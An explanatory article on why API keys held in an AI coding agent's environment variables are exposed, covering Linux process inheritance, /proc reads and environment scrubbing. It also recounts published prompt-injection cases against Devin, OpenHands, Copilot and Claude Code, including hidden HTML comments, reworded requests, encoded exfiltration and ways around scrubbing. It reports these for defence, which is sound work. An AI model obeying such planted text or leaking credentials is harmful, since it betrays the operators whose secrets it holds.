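# Why secrets in an AI agent's environment variables are exposed to prompt injection and malicious packages

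## How API keys come to be inside an AI agent's process

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop with an ordinary program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading files, running commands and sending requests to online services. Many of those services require callers to identify themselves, usually with an API key or access token, a string of characters sent with each request. Developers commonly supply it as an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. This is reasonable for most software but risky for agents, because an agent reads text and often runs code that strangers wrote, and either can give a stranger a copy of the key.

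### Processes and what they inherit

A process is a running program with its own memory, user identity and environment. The environment is a list of text strings, each by convention in the form name=value. On Linux, a process gets this list when its program starts, according to Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*. One entry might hold the path of the user's home directory, another the user's preferred language. A value can be any string, so the operating system treats a password in the list the same way it treats a language setting.

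When a shell, the program that reads typed commands, starts a compiler or a web browser, the shell is the parent process and the new process is its child. The child normally receives a copy of the parent's environment. If a developer puts a key into the shell's environment, every program she launches from that shell afterwards gets the key too, whether or not it has any use for it. A shell can set a variable for one command only, and a parent can give its child a shorter list of variables, but the default is to copy everything.

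The manual page includes a security warning that users have tricked system commands into misbehaving by setting unusual values for variables those commands rely on. It does not cover programs inheriting secrets they do not need.

### Why developers keep keys there

The best-known statement of the practice is *III. Config* (Wiggins, 2011), a chapter of the "twelve-factor app", a set of guidelines for building software that runs as an online service. Wiggins was writing against developers' habit of typing passwords and keys into their source code, where everyone who could read the code could read them. Colleagues copy source code, contractors see it, and companies publish it. His test was whether a team could release its code as open source without compromising any credentials.

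One way to keep API keys out of the code was to put them in separate configuration files. The current text of The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* calls this a big improvement, but warns that a developer can easily commit such a file to the repository by accident and that the files tend to end up in different places and formats. Environment variables avoid both problems. They work in any programming language and on any operating system, and an operator can change one without touching the code. A later retrospective, *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created*, still recommends them for most teams, partly because replacing a key takes only a new value and a restart.

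All of this protects the key from someone who has the source code, but not from the running program, and in 2011 there was little reason to try. The Twelve-Factor App addresses developers who build services and the engineers who operate them, so the program that reads the key is one that the same team wrote or chose. A shop's payment software, for example, needs the payment key to do its job. This unstated trust in the program was never fully justified, because ordinary applications also contain other people's packages. But an ordinary application follows its code, while an agent's next action can depend on text it has just read.

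### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request for an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

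The model usually runs on the provider's servers, and the harness runs on the user's side. To identify itself to the provider, the harness must attach a credential to each request, in a header separate from the prompt. Nearly every agent that uses a commercial model therefore starts with at least one secret, the model API key or an equivalent login token. The model does not need to see this secret, which enters its context only if some tool output contains it.

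Codex's shell tool, however, starts child processes of the harness on the local machine, and these inherit every environment variable that the harness doesn't remove first. A key the harness needs only to call the model can therefore reach compilers, test programs and installers that don't need it.

An agent's other tools often require more keys. Many agents reach outside services through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, small programs that use a common standard to present a service's functions to the model as tools. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access.

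Nearly all of these secrets are bearer credentials. Whoever holds one can use it, as Ganesan puts it, "from any machine, for anything they permit". The service checks the string but doesn't verify who sent it, so a copy works as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't see anything missing. Passkeys, which now replace passwords on many websites, work differently. The private key signs a new challenge at each login, often inside secure hardware, and is never sent to the website.

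### Where agents run, and what they hold there

On a developer's laptop, an agent normally runs under the developer's own account. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that the agent therefore has the same access as the user, including to secrets and logins. Ganesan lists credentials commonly found on such a machine, such as an SSH key for logging in to other machines, a GitHub personal access token, a cloud provider's login profile and a token for publishing packages. Several of these are stored in files, but the model API key often comes from an environment variable. Docker's *Codex* guide, for instance, gives exporting the key in the shell as one way to authenticate the agent. Developers who don't want to retype that command put it in a shell start-up file, which makes the key available in every new shell. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports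 that a team's audit of its own fleet of agents found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user of the machine could read, and in ".env" files (plain lists of variables) in the agents' working directories.

The second common place is a continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that runs automated jobs such as tests or reviews when something happens in a code repository. On GitHub's service, GitHub Actions, a repository's maintainers define these jobs in a workflow file. An event, such as a new bug report, starts the workflow, each job runs on its own runner, and the steps in each job run commands or ready-made components (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*). Agents are now available as ready-made components too. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports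 that a GitHub search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to the component for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini.

Runners hold many secrets because they automate tasks that need permission. Depending on its configuration, a runner may receive a repository token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and API keys for third-party services, according to Microsoft. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that, by default, an agent's tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files "visible to all processes" on the runner's virtual machine.

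The third place is a hosted sandbox, a restricted virtual machine or container that an AI company runs for its customers. It does not contain the keys on the developer's laptop. Which secrets it does hold depends on what the customer configures and how the provider delivers it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, any command the agent runs can read the variables a user sets (apart from a group reserved for telemetry), but the user's real GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine. OpenAI makes secrets available to Codex's cloud version only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Amazon's coding agent Kiro receives its secrets as environment variables while it works, and Kiro's *Environment Variables* page warns that the agent may leak them "through code changes, logs, or external requests". OpenAI's *Sandbox security* guide tells customers that injecting a stored secret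 into the environment exposes it to whatever code the agent generates. It recommends a credential broker, a separate trusted program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf.

### Two ways to reach a key

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. An attacker can do this without any access to the agent by putting the instructions in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes this indirect form among the attacks open to complete outsiders. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that nothing in that stream reliably separates what the model should obey from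 what it should only read.

A malicious dependency is a software package that someone wrote or altered to harm whoever installs or runs it. Programmers build on packages that other people publish, often hundreds of them, and each can bring in more. Kim and colleagues put malicious packages in a different category from injected prompts. A malicious package does its damage by running as code, so it does not have to mislead the model. A coding agent that installs packages as part of its work may well run one.

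### A running example

Suppose the maintainers of an open-source project set up a triage agent, a coding agent that sorts incoming bug reports. Whenever anyone files a report on the project's public page, a workflow runs the agent on a CI runner. The agent reads the report, tries to reproduce the bug by installing the project's packages and running its tests, and posts its findings in a comment.

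The agent needs two secrets for this, and the workflow file supplies both as environment variables. One is a model API key, which the maintainers keep in GitHub's store of repository secrets. The other is a repository token, which the agent uses to post its comment. A thief could use the model API key for longer. GitHub issues a new repository token for each job and limits its permissions to the one repository. The token expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The model API key doesn't expire automatically. According to Anthropic's instructions, deleting the repository secret leaves the key valid, so a maintainer who wants to retire it must also delete it in the company's console.

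GitHub's runner program is at the top of the process tree and starts a process for each step of the job. For the triage step, that process is the harness, which has both secrets in its environment. When the model outputs a request for a shell command, the harness starts a shell. The shell then starts the program named in the command, such as a version-control program, the test suite, or a package manager, which fetches and installs packages. The package manager may in turn start a script that came with one of the packages. That script is a great-grandchild of the harness and can inherit both secrets, even though the maintainers may never have heard of its author. The model is not in the tree because it runs on its provider's servers and exchanges text with the harness over the network.

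By default, Anthropic's component refuses to start for a user without write access to the repository, so the project in the example has switched that check off. Some real projects also let strangers start runs. GitHub Security Lab reported a triage workflow that started on public issues (GitHub's name for bug reports and requests) and had access to a model API key. Wang and colleagues found that a workflow OpenAI used to label issues in the public Codex repository was set to admit all users. Of the 1,033 ready-made components they examined, only 21 offered an explicit check on who was calling them. Such a check covers only the person who triggers the run, and a trusted maintainer can trigger a run on a report that a stranger wrote.

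The example uses bug reports rather than proposed code changes because, on public repositories, GitHub withholds secrets from runs that start from an outsider's copy of the code, at least under the ordinary trigger. It has no equivalent rule for the text of a bug report.

### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

The attacker in this example is weak by the usual standards of computer security. He can either file a bug report containing any text he likes, or he controls a package that the project installs, directly or through another package. Isbarov and colleagues assume an outsider who can file a bug report but cannot change the main code or read the secret store, and has no administrator rights. The attacker does not control the runner's operating system, the harness, the model's provider or any maintainer's account. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) makes much the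 same assumptions for coding agents in general.

An attacker who writes a malicious package is in a stronger position than one who writes a bug report. The bug report can only influence what the model asks for, and the attack may fail if the model ignores it. The package's code runs on the machine, with the same user privileges as the agent in the case Ganesan describes, and the model's good judgement can't stop code that has already started.

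Joos and Pradel list several possible goals for an attacker, including destroying files, taking control of the machine and using it to attack others. Here the attacker wants a copy of a key. With the model API key, he can run up usage on the project's account from anywhere until someone revokes it. The repository token gives him at most a few hours, but in that time he can do anything to the project that the token allows. After reading the key on the runner, he must also get the copy to a place where he can collect it, such as his own server or a public comment that the triage agent already has permission to post under the bug report.

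## Which code can read a process's environment variables

The triage agent's harness has a model API key and a repository token in its environment. On Linux, code inside the harness process can read both, and so can any program that inherits them when the harness starts it. Other processes running under the same user account can often read them too, even if they didn't inherit them.

### Code inside the process

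All the code in a process shares one memory. When a typical program starts, Linux loads the libraries it needs into that memory, according to the Linux man-pages entry for *execve*. A library can then read environment variables just as the program's own code can. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces permissions between processes but doesn't distinguish a library from the program that loaded it. Packages that a Python or JavaScript program imports normally run inside its process too.

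The packages that make up the harness can therefore read both of its secrets. Add-ons that run in the same process can also read them, such as Claude Code's "mods", which Anthropic describes as running their own code inside Claude Code.

Some of the agent's tools also run inside its process. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code lists five, which read, search and change files, and contrasts them with the shell tool, whose commands run as child processes. The model can't run its own code through a file-reading tool, but it chooses which file the harness opens.

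### Programs the process starts

To start a new program on Linux, a process first copies itself, including its environment variables. The copy then makes a call that replaces its program with the new one and passes it a list of variables. Most software passes its own list unchanged, but the caller can remove some or all of the variables. The new program can't recover the missing values from the old program's memory, because the call overwrites that memory.

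After that, the two environments are separate. If the harness deletes a key ten minutes into a job, a test server it started in the first minute still has a copy of the key.

Even if the parent passes an empty environment list, files it has open stay open in the new program by default, according to Linux man-pages. If the harness has a credentials file open when it starts a command, and hasn't marked the file to close when the new program starts, the command may be able to read it.

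### Other processes of the same user

Linux presents information about running processes as files under /proc. Each process has a numbered subdirectory containing a file named "environ", which holds the environment variables the process started with. Any program that can open files can try to read it.

The kernel decides whether to allow this with the check it also uses for debuggers, which inspect other programs while they run. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* gives the rule, which for this file comes to the following:

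1. A process always passes the check for itself.
2. Otherwise, the reader's user and group IDs must match those of the target process, unless the reader has a special privilege called CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which the administrator account (root) normally has.
3. The target must be "dumpable", as ordinary programs are by default. The same privilege overrides this condition.
4. The kernel's security modules can still refuse. One that always runs requires the reader to have at least the target's privileges and to be in the same user namespace (a separate set of user IDs and privileges). CAP_SYS_PTRACE in the target's namespace overrides this too.

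The rule applies regardless of which process started which. In the running example, a package's install script is a great-grandchild of the harness and normally runs under the same user account, so it can read the harness's variables from /proc even if the package manager gave it an empty environment.

Yama, a Linux security module, can stop an install script from reading the harness's live memory, but not the environment the harness started with. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes the attack the module is meant to prevent, in which someone who takes over one of a user's programs, such as a chat client, attaches to her browser or SSH session and extracts credentials from it. Yama's default setting lets an unprivileged process attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has named it as a permitted debugger, so an install script can't attach to the harness above it.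 But Yama restricts only "attach" operations, and the kernel classes opening the environ file as a "read", which it considers less dangerous. Under this setting, a key that the harness fetched after it started is harder for the script to get than one in an environment variable, provided the script can't fetch it from the same source.

The check fails if the agent's commands run under a different user account from the harness. It also fails if the harness marks itself as not dumpable, as ssh-agent, a program that holds SSH keys, already does. Marking a process this way also changes who owns its files in /proc, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_DUMPABLE(2const)* (2026). Starting a new program normally makes the process dumpable again, so a launch script can't set this in advance, and the harness has to mark itself each time it starts. Neither measure helps if the agent's commands can become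 root.

### Containers, macOS and Windows

A container is a group of Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. It usually has its own process namespace, so its /proc directory lists only the processes inside it. A command in such a container can't read the environment variables of a program outside it. If the harness also runs in the container, /proc lists it too, and the same check as on a laptop determines whether the command can read its variables.

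This second arrangement is common. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists containers and virtual machines among the options that put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary. These options protect the rest of the machine from the agent, but they don't separate the harness's environment variables from the commands it runs.

macOS and Windows also pass a parent's variables to its children by default, and code inside a process can read that process's variables there as well. Neither system has Linux's /proc directory, so a tool that only opens files has no equivalent file to read. Both have other interfaces for inspecting processes, with their own permission rules, so the missing file doesn't mean that one program can never read another's environment.

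Vendors' protections also vary by operating system. Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands uses Apple's Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap tool on Linux. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows. Anthropic warns that Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows itself.

### Why deleting a variable may not remove it

A program can read a key when it starts and then delete the variable, which is worth doing because programs it starts later won't inherit the key. But the environ file shows the initial environment and, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), does not reflect later changes made with the usual functions. Another process that passes the check can therefore still find the key there after the program has deleted the variable.

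Deleting the environment variable usually leaves other copies of the key in the program's memory. A harness that needs the key for its next request to the model has to keep it somewhere, perhaps in a settings object or a prepared request header.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code lets users list variables in a settings file and writes them into its own environment. By the manual's rule, a key added to a running process this way should not appear in that process's environ file, but commands started later can inherit it, and it is still in the settings file on disk. Removing the key from that file unsets it only at the next launch.

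### Files, memory and the model's context

A .env file is an ordinary text file, separate from the process's environment. Programs commonly read it at start-up and turn each line into an environment variable, so a secret in the file ends up in both places. A child process started without that variable can still read the secret from the file if its user has permission.

A sandbox can still let commands read secrets. By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox lets commands read most of the computer's files, including credential files. Anthropic states that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name the files and variables they want to protect. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file also doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules.

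If a tool's output contains the key, for example because a test printed its settings, the key also enters the model's context. The harness then sends the key to the model's provider with every request that includes that output, and may save it in a transcript. Deleting the variable afterward doesn't remove these copies.

Redacting an agent's output can keep a key off the screen and out of a log, but it doesn't stop any program from reading the environment variable that holds the key. *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code*, a guide from Dotenvx, which makes a tool for .env files, describes a setup in which Claude Code receives the real variables and the tool replaces matching values in what Claude prints.

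| Where the key is | What can read it | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Code in the process, children that inherit it, and other processes that pass the /proc check | A shorter list for children, plus a separate user account or process namespace | Blocking access to .env files |
| .env file | Any process with permission to open it | File permissions, and read rules that cover both shell commands and file tools | Removing variables from child processes |
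| Process memory | Code in the process, and debuggers that the kernel allows to attach | Running untrusted code in another process, Yama, or marking the process as not dumpable | Deleting the environment variable |
| Model's context | The model, its provider, and anyone who can read the transcript | Keeping the key out of tool output | Deleting the variable or adding a sandbox afterwards |

### Environment scrubbing

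Environment scrubbing means removing secrets from a child process's environment variables before starting it. It suits agents well because the programs they start almost never need the model API key.

The harness needs a rule for which variables count as secrets. In Codex, users can start from an empty list or a small core set and add only what a task requires, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. They can also exclude variables by name, and an automatic filter can drop those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A name filter misses, for example, a password stored in a variable called DATABASE_URL. Starting from an empty list avoids this, but commands fail until someone adds back every variable they need.

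Claude Code's version removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, other variables it recognizes as credentials, and passwords embedded in package registry URLs. Anthropic says this applies to child processes that run shell commands, hooks (commands that users set to run at certain points in a session) and local MCP servers. The parent process keeps its credentials so it can still call the model.

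Removing secrets from a child process's environment isn't enough if the child can read the environment of a parent that still has them. GitHub's Copilot Agent filtered sensitive variables out of the environment of its shell commands. The filter may have removed every variable it was supposed to, but the parent process kept the full set. Techzine reported that a researcher named Guan showed that a command in the filtered shell could read the parent's variables with a standard tool for listing processes. The attack, which SecurityWeek also covered, got past Copilot's secret scanning and network firewall as well.

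On Linux, Anthropic's scrubbing setting deals with this by also giving shell commands their own process namespace, where the harness has no /proc entry for them to read. Commands that list or stop processes also can't reach anything outside the namespace, which can inconvenience developers. Claude Code's GitHub Action, the ready-made component for running the agent in a workflow, turns the setting on automatically when a project admits users without write access, so the triage agent in the running example would have it.

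### The file-reading tool in Claude Code's GitHub Action

In June 2026, Microsoft published a way around this protection. To activate scrubbing, its researchers set up a lab workflow that users without write access could trigger. Shell commands ran in a bubblewrap sandbox with a cleaned environment. The Read tool, however, ran as a function inside the harness process, outside the sandbox.

The researchers planted text that could appear in an issue or comment, disguised as a compliance review. In response, the model used the Read tool to request the environ file of its own process. The harness opened the file itself, so the process was reading its own environment, which the first step of the kernel's check always allows. The file contained the unscrubbed Anthropic API key, and the tool returned it to the model as ordinary file contents.

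The scrubbing worked as designed. It covers only the environments of child processes, and reading a file this way doesn't start one. The process namespace didn't prevent the read either, because it hides the harness from shell commands but not from itself.

Microsoft's researchers first obtained an interactive shell on the runner and had a frontier AI model look for weaknesses from there. After an hour, it had found nothing they could use. They then gave the model the Action's source code and the obfuscated code of the software kit underneath it. With their guidance, the model found that the Read tool took a different path. An hour's search is only weak evidence that the shell was secure, but the result is consistent with the flaw being elsewhere.

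Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code version 2.1.128. Since then, the Read tool has blocked access to some sensitive files in /proc, whatever the user's settings. Microsoft doesn't list all of these files.

This closes the route Microsoft used, but the Read tool still runs in the same process that holds the key, and Anthropic still describes Read, Edit and WebFetch as running inside Claude Code. The protection now depends on the harness recognizing every dangerous path, including different paths to the same file, and on any similar tool applying the same check. A kernel boundary doesn't require a list of dangerous paths. As Microsoft points out, if the Read tool had run in the same sandboxed subprocess as the shell, the environment it read wouldn't have contained the key. Anthropic may have chosen the narrower fix for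 practical reasons, since moving file tools into another process is a bigger change than blocking certain paths.

### Which side of the boundary each tool is on

For the triage agent, the boundary between processes therefore matters more than the boundary around the whole agent. The harness calls the model, so its process needs the model API key. The maintainers or the harness's developers then have to determine which process each tool runs in.

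Commands run by the shell tool should not have access to the key, and neither should the test suite, the package manager or any install scripts, which all descend from the shell. This requires both removing the key from their environment and blocking them from reading the harness's copy through /proc. Without the block, an install script can still get the key from the harness.

The built-in file tools run inside the harness's process, which holds the key, and a stranger's bug report can influence which path they open. The harness's developers can move these tools into a separate process that lacks the key and has no access to the harness's process, or leave them in place and check every path. A separate process is safer because the key isn't there to be read if a dangerous path is missed.

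Claude Code's scrubbing setting removes recognized credentials from the environments of local MCP servers and hooks, which run as separate processes. But Anthropic notes that they run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access, and the process namespace that the setting adds is for shell commands. Under the kernel's rule, a hostile MCP server running under the same user account as the harness could therefore read the harness's starting environment through /proc, unless some other barrier prevents it.

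The maintainers need to handle the repository token separately because the agent uses it to post comments. If the agent posts them by running a shell command, a scrubber that removes the token from the shell's environment will break the job, but leaving it there exposes it to the package manager and the install scripts. The maintainers can avoid this by having the harness, or a separate program with its own barrier, post the comments. An install script would then find neither secret in its own environment and couldn't read the harness's environment, although it could still search any files on the runner that its user account can open.

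## How text the agent reads becomes an action that exposes the key

A stranger who files a bug report can't run programs on the triage agent's runner. The agent can, and the report's text influences which programs it runs. The argument that this puts the key at risk has four premises:

1. To do its job, the agent must read text that strangers wrote.
2. The model has no reliable way to tell that text apart from its operator's instructions.
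3. The harness carries out the actions the model asks for.
4. It does so with the access of a process that can reach the key.

When all four conditions hold in the same run, planted text can lead the agent to read the key in one action and send it out in another. Maintainers would close this route if they could make any one of the conditions false.

### Reading text from strangers

A stranger can steal a coding agent's secrets by posting a GitHub issue that the agent later reads. *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes April 2025 tests of Devin, a coding agent from Cognition that receives users' stored secrets as environment variables. The researcher planted instructions in an issue about a runtime error, then asked Devin, as any user might, to investigate the latest open issue. Devin followed the instructions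 and sent its environment variables to an outside server. Its first few requests failed, but it corrected them. In other tests, Devin leaked secrets through its web browser and through an image in the chat window whose URL contained them.

Maintainers could try to limit an agent to text from people they trust. This helps an agent that works only on a company's private code, but it's hard to enforce on a public project. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes two ways around the write-access check in Claude Code's GitHub Action.

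One was a flaw in the check itself. It let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had approved it. But anyone can register an App, and an App can open an issue on any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. Only one of the Action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, so in the other mode a stranger's text could reach the model.

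The other way was for an attacker who could edit issues to wait until a trusted user mentioned Claude in one, then change the text before the agent fetched it. The check would pass because a trusted user had started the run. RyotaK described how an outsider could get permission to edit issues by first stealing a token from a triage workflow that was open to everyone.

Having a person read the text first doesn't guarantee that it's safe either. Aonan Guan, the researcher who got past Copilot's environment filter, published that attack in April 2026 as one of three he called "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. Copilot starts work on an issue only when someone assigns the issue to it, so Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent receives. The maintainer would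 see a harmless request and assign it to Copilot.

Some text reaches the model without anyone asking for it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in a conversation. The preview can include a page description that the user never sees.

### Telling data from instructions

Developers give models a way to separate data from instructions. The harness marks each part of the prompt with a role, such as system instructions, the user's message, the model's reasoning or tool output. Training teaches the model to follow the user and to treat tool output only as information. A bug report that the agent fetches arrives as tool output, so a well-trained model should read it without following any instructions in it.

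*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer a text's role mostly from how it sounds. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to recognize the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked messages from real users as tool output. Across four open models, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that the model was representing these messages as user text, and at most 20% that it was representing them as tool output.

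They also tested the idea by attacking an agent that had shell access and a local file of secrets. The agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. When the command was only disguised as a user's message, the attack succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model except a small open one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the researchers added fabricated reasoning that imitated the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

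A separate chat experiment suggests that the style of the fabricated reasoning mattered more than its logic. Absurd justifications for a harmful request worked about as often as plausible ones (60% vs. 63%), but rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

The probes covered only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal evidence doesn't extend directly to larger commercial models. But the chat experiment included OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and fabricated reasoning got models to comply with 17% to 52% of harmful requests.

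Models do not always obey planted text, but their refusal can depend on the wording of the request, which the attacker controls. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes a 2025 attack on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in which text on a web page tried to get the GitHub token from the agent's container. The model refused when the text asked for the token directly, but complied when the researcher reworded the request as a search for a pattern of characters. OpenHands recognized the token as a secret and hid it in its output, so the researcher had the agent encode it first. OpenHands then sent out the encoded token by loading an image whose address contained it, without the user clicking anything.

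### From the model's request to an action

The model only produces text, and operators can configure the harness, which is ordinary software, not to act on it. They can remove the shell tool, permit only certain commands, or require a person's approval.

Many deployments let the agent do far more than its task requires. Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that checks proposed code changes, inserted the title of each change into Claude's prompt and didn't restrict Claude's tools. Guan wrote a title that led the model to run commands and list the credentials it found. The component then posted the credentials as a security finding in a comment on the proposed change. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect them less noticeably.

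A short list of permitted tools doesn't necessarily prevent this. The triage workflow in Claude Code's own repository allowed the agent to list labels and to read, search and update issues. Claude Code also runs some file-reading commands without approval. RyotaK wrote an issue that resembled an error message, and the model ran the commands in the issue to try to recover from the apparent error. It could get the secrets with a file-reading command and publish them with the permitted tool for updating issues.

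Even a command for viewing an issue could send data out, because it accepted web addresses as well as issue numbers. Anthropic responded with a wrapper that accepts only issue numbers. RyotaK has reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

Asking a person to approve every action is stricter, but Lan and colleagues argue that it removes much of the benefit of automation. Users also often can't judge whether a request described as a connectivity check is legitimate. On a CI runner, usually nobody is watching to approve the action.

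The more promising option is to let the agent do very little. If a triage agent only has to choose a label, the harness can accept one label from a fixed list and ignore everything else the model produces. Planted text could then cause a wrong label but not a leak. The agent in the running example can't be this limited, because it has to install packages and run tests to reproduce bugs.

### What the action can reach

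The gaps in Copilot's filter and Claude Code's scrubbing were flaws in particular designs. A complete barrier between the agent's commands and the key would make the fourth premise false, but maintainers may not know everything that needs protecting. The most valuable secrets in RyotaK's attack were ones the maintainers hadn't supplied. GitHub can give a job a signed identity token that proves to outside services which workflow is running and in which repository. The credentials for requesting this token are in the job's environment variables. Claude Code's Action exchanges the identity token with Anthropic's servers for one that allows changes to the repository's code, issues and workflow files.

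An attacker who copied the request credentials could repeat this exchange and take over the repository. The Action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the Action's code and reached the projects that use it. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories, and there is no public sign that anyone used this exact path against a live target.

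### How vendors responded

The table summarizes six demonstrations, based on the researchers' accounts and on what Guan told SecurityWeek about Google's fix.

| Agent | Who could write the text | What the attack reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Anyone who could open an issue that Devin would read | The user's stored secrets | Cognition acknowledged the report but didn't answer questions about a fix in the 120 days before publication |
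| OpenHands | The author of a web page the agent opened | GitHub token | All-Hands AI agreed to look at the report, then next replied on the day of publication, almost five months after receiving it |
| Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who could propose a code change | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Anthropic rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Anyone who could open or comment on an issue | Gemini API key | Google added warnings to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
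| Copilot Agent | The author of an issue that a maintainer assigned to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | Anyone who registered a GitHub App, or any GitHub user where the workflow admitted everyone | Credentials leading to write access to the repository | Anthropic fixed the App check in four days, added other protections over the following months and paid $4,800 |

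The attack on Claude Code Security Review affects fewer repositories than the table suggests. GitHub normally withholds secrets from outsiders' code changes, and the attack works only on repositories that make an exception.

Some of these fixes left the underlying problem in place. In Security Review, Anthropic blocked a command that lists running processes, but Guan pointed out that other commands reveal the same information. Google added warnings but left Gemini's tools unchanged, so the protection depends on the model following the warnings. Anthropic described Security Review as "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which leaves the protection to whoever installs it.

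Anthropic went further in its changes to the GitHub Action, which now rejects Apps by default, ignores text that someone edits after the run starts, and removes secrets from child processes. It also no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, since the summary could reveal secrets. These protections work even if the model doesn't recognize the attack.

### How often the attacks work

Lan and colleagues measured how often planted text led to a leak, using a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send an API key to the attacker's server. The researchers varied where on the page the instruction was, whether the link went there directly or through redirects, and whether the agent had to send the key whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. The agent leaked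 data in 423 of those runs (88%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages.

Instructions to send the key in one piece worked in 238 of 240 runs, while instructions to split it worked in 185 of 240, apparently because the model sometimes lost track of the extra steps. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of a leak.

These conditions favored the attacker. The key was already in the model's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would fetch one from an environment variable. The model was also much weaker than those in commercial coding agents. The experiment is more useful for comparing defenses, each of which the researchers tested in 30 runs. A warning in the system prompt reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking web content as untrusted had no effect by itself, but combining it with the warning reduced the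 rate to 57%. An allow-list of network destinations reduced it to zero, even though the model tried to send the key in every run. The attacker's address was plainly outside the list, though, and an attacker who can use a permitted site would be harder to stop.

Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for the same command to upload a file and sampled 1,000 attempts. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the probes classified the command as user text. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. A model's measured injection rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the testers try.

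The experiment closest to the triage agent's working conditions tested hostile code rather than misleading text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 real projects after planting data-stealing code in their configuration or test files. They counted an attack as successful if a secret arrived at a mock server. Over 1,920 runs, the success rate depended strongly on the task:

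| Task given to the agent | Successful thefts |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agents' caution also depended on the task. Agents setting up a project often inspected its configuration files and noticed the hostile code, while those running tests tended to treat the test files as something to execute. Adding security rules to the agents' instructions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

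### Whether better models solve the problem

Models have improved at resisting familiar attacks, as the 0% to 2% rates in the upload experiment show. In a real attack in February 2026, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw tried to inject instructions into a Claude-based code reviewer through a configuration file, and The Hacker News reports that Claude recognized the attempt and refused. The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the measured success rates may be too high for the models agents use now.

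Newer models aren't necessarily safer, though. Zhu and colleagues compared several set-ups and found the highest theft rates in Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the lowest in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Codex and Claude Code are different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

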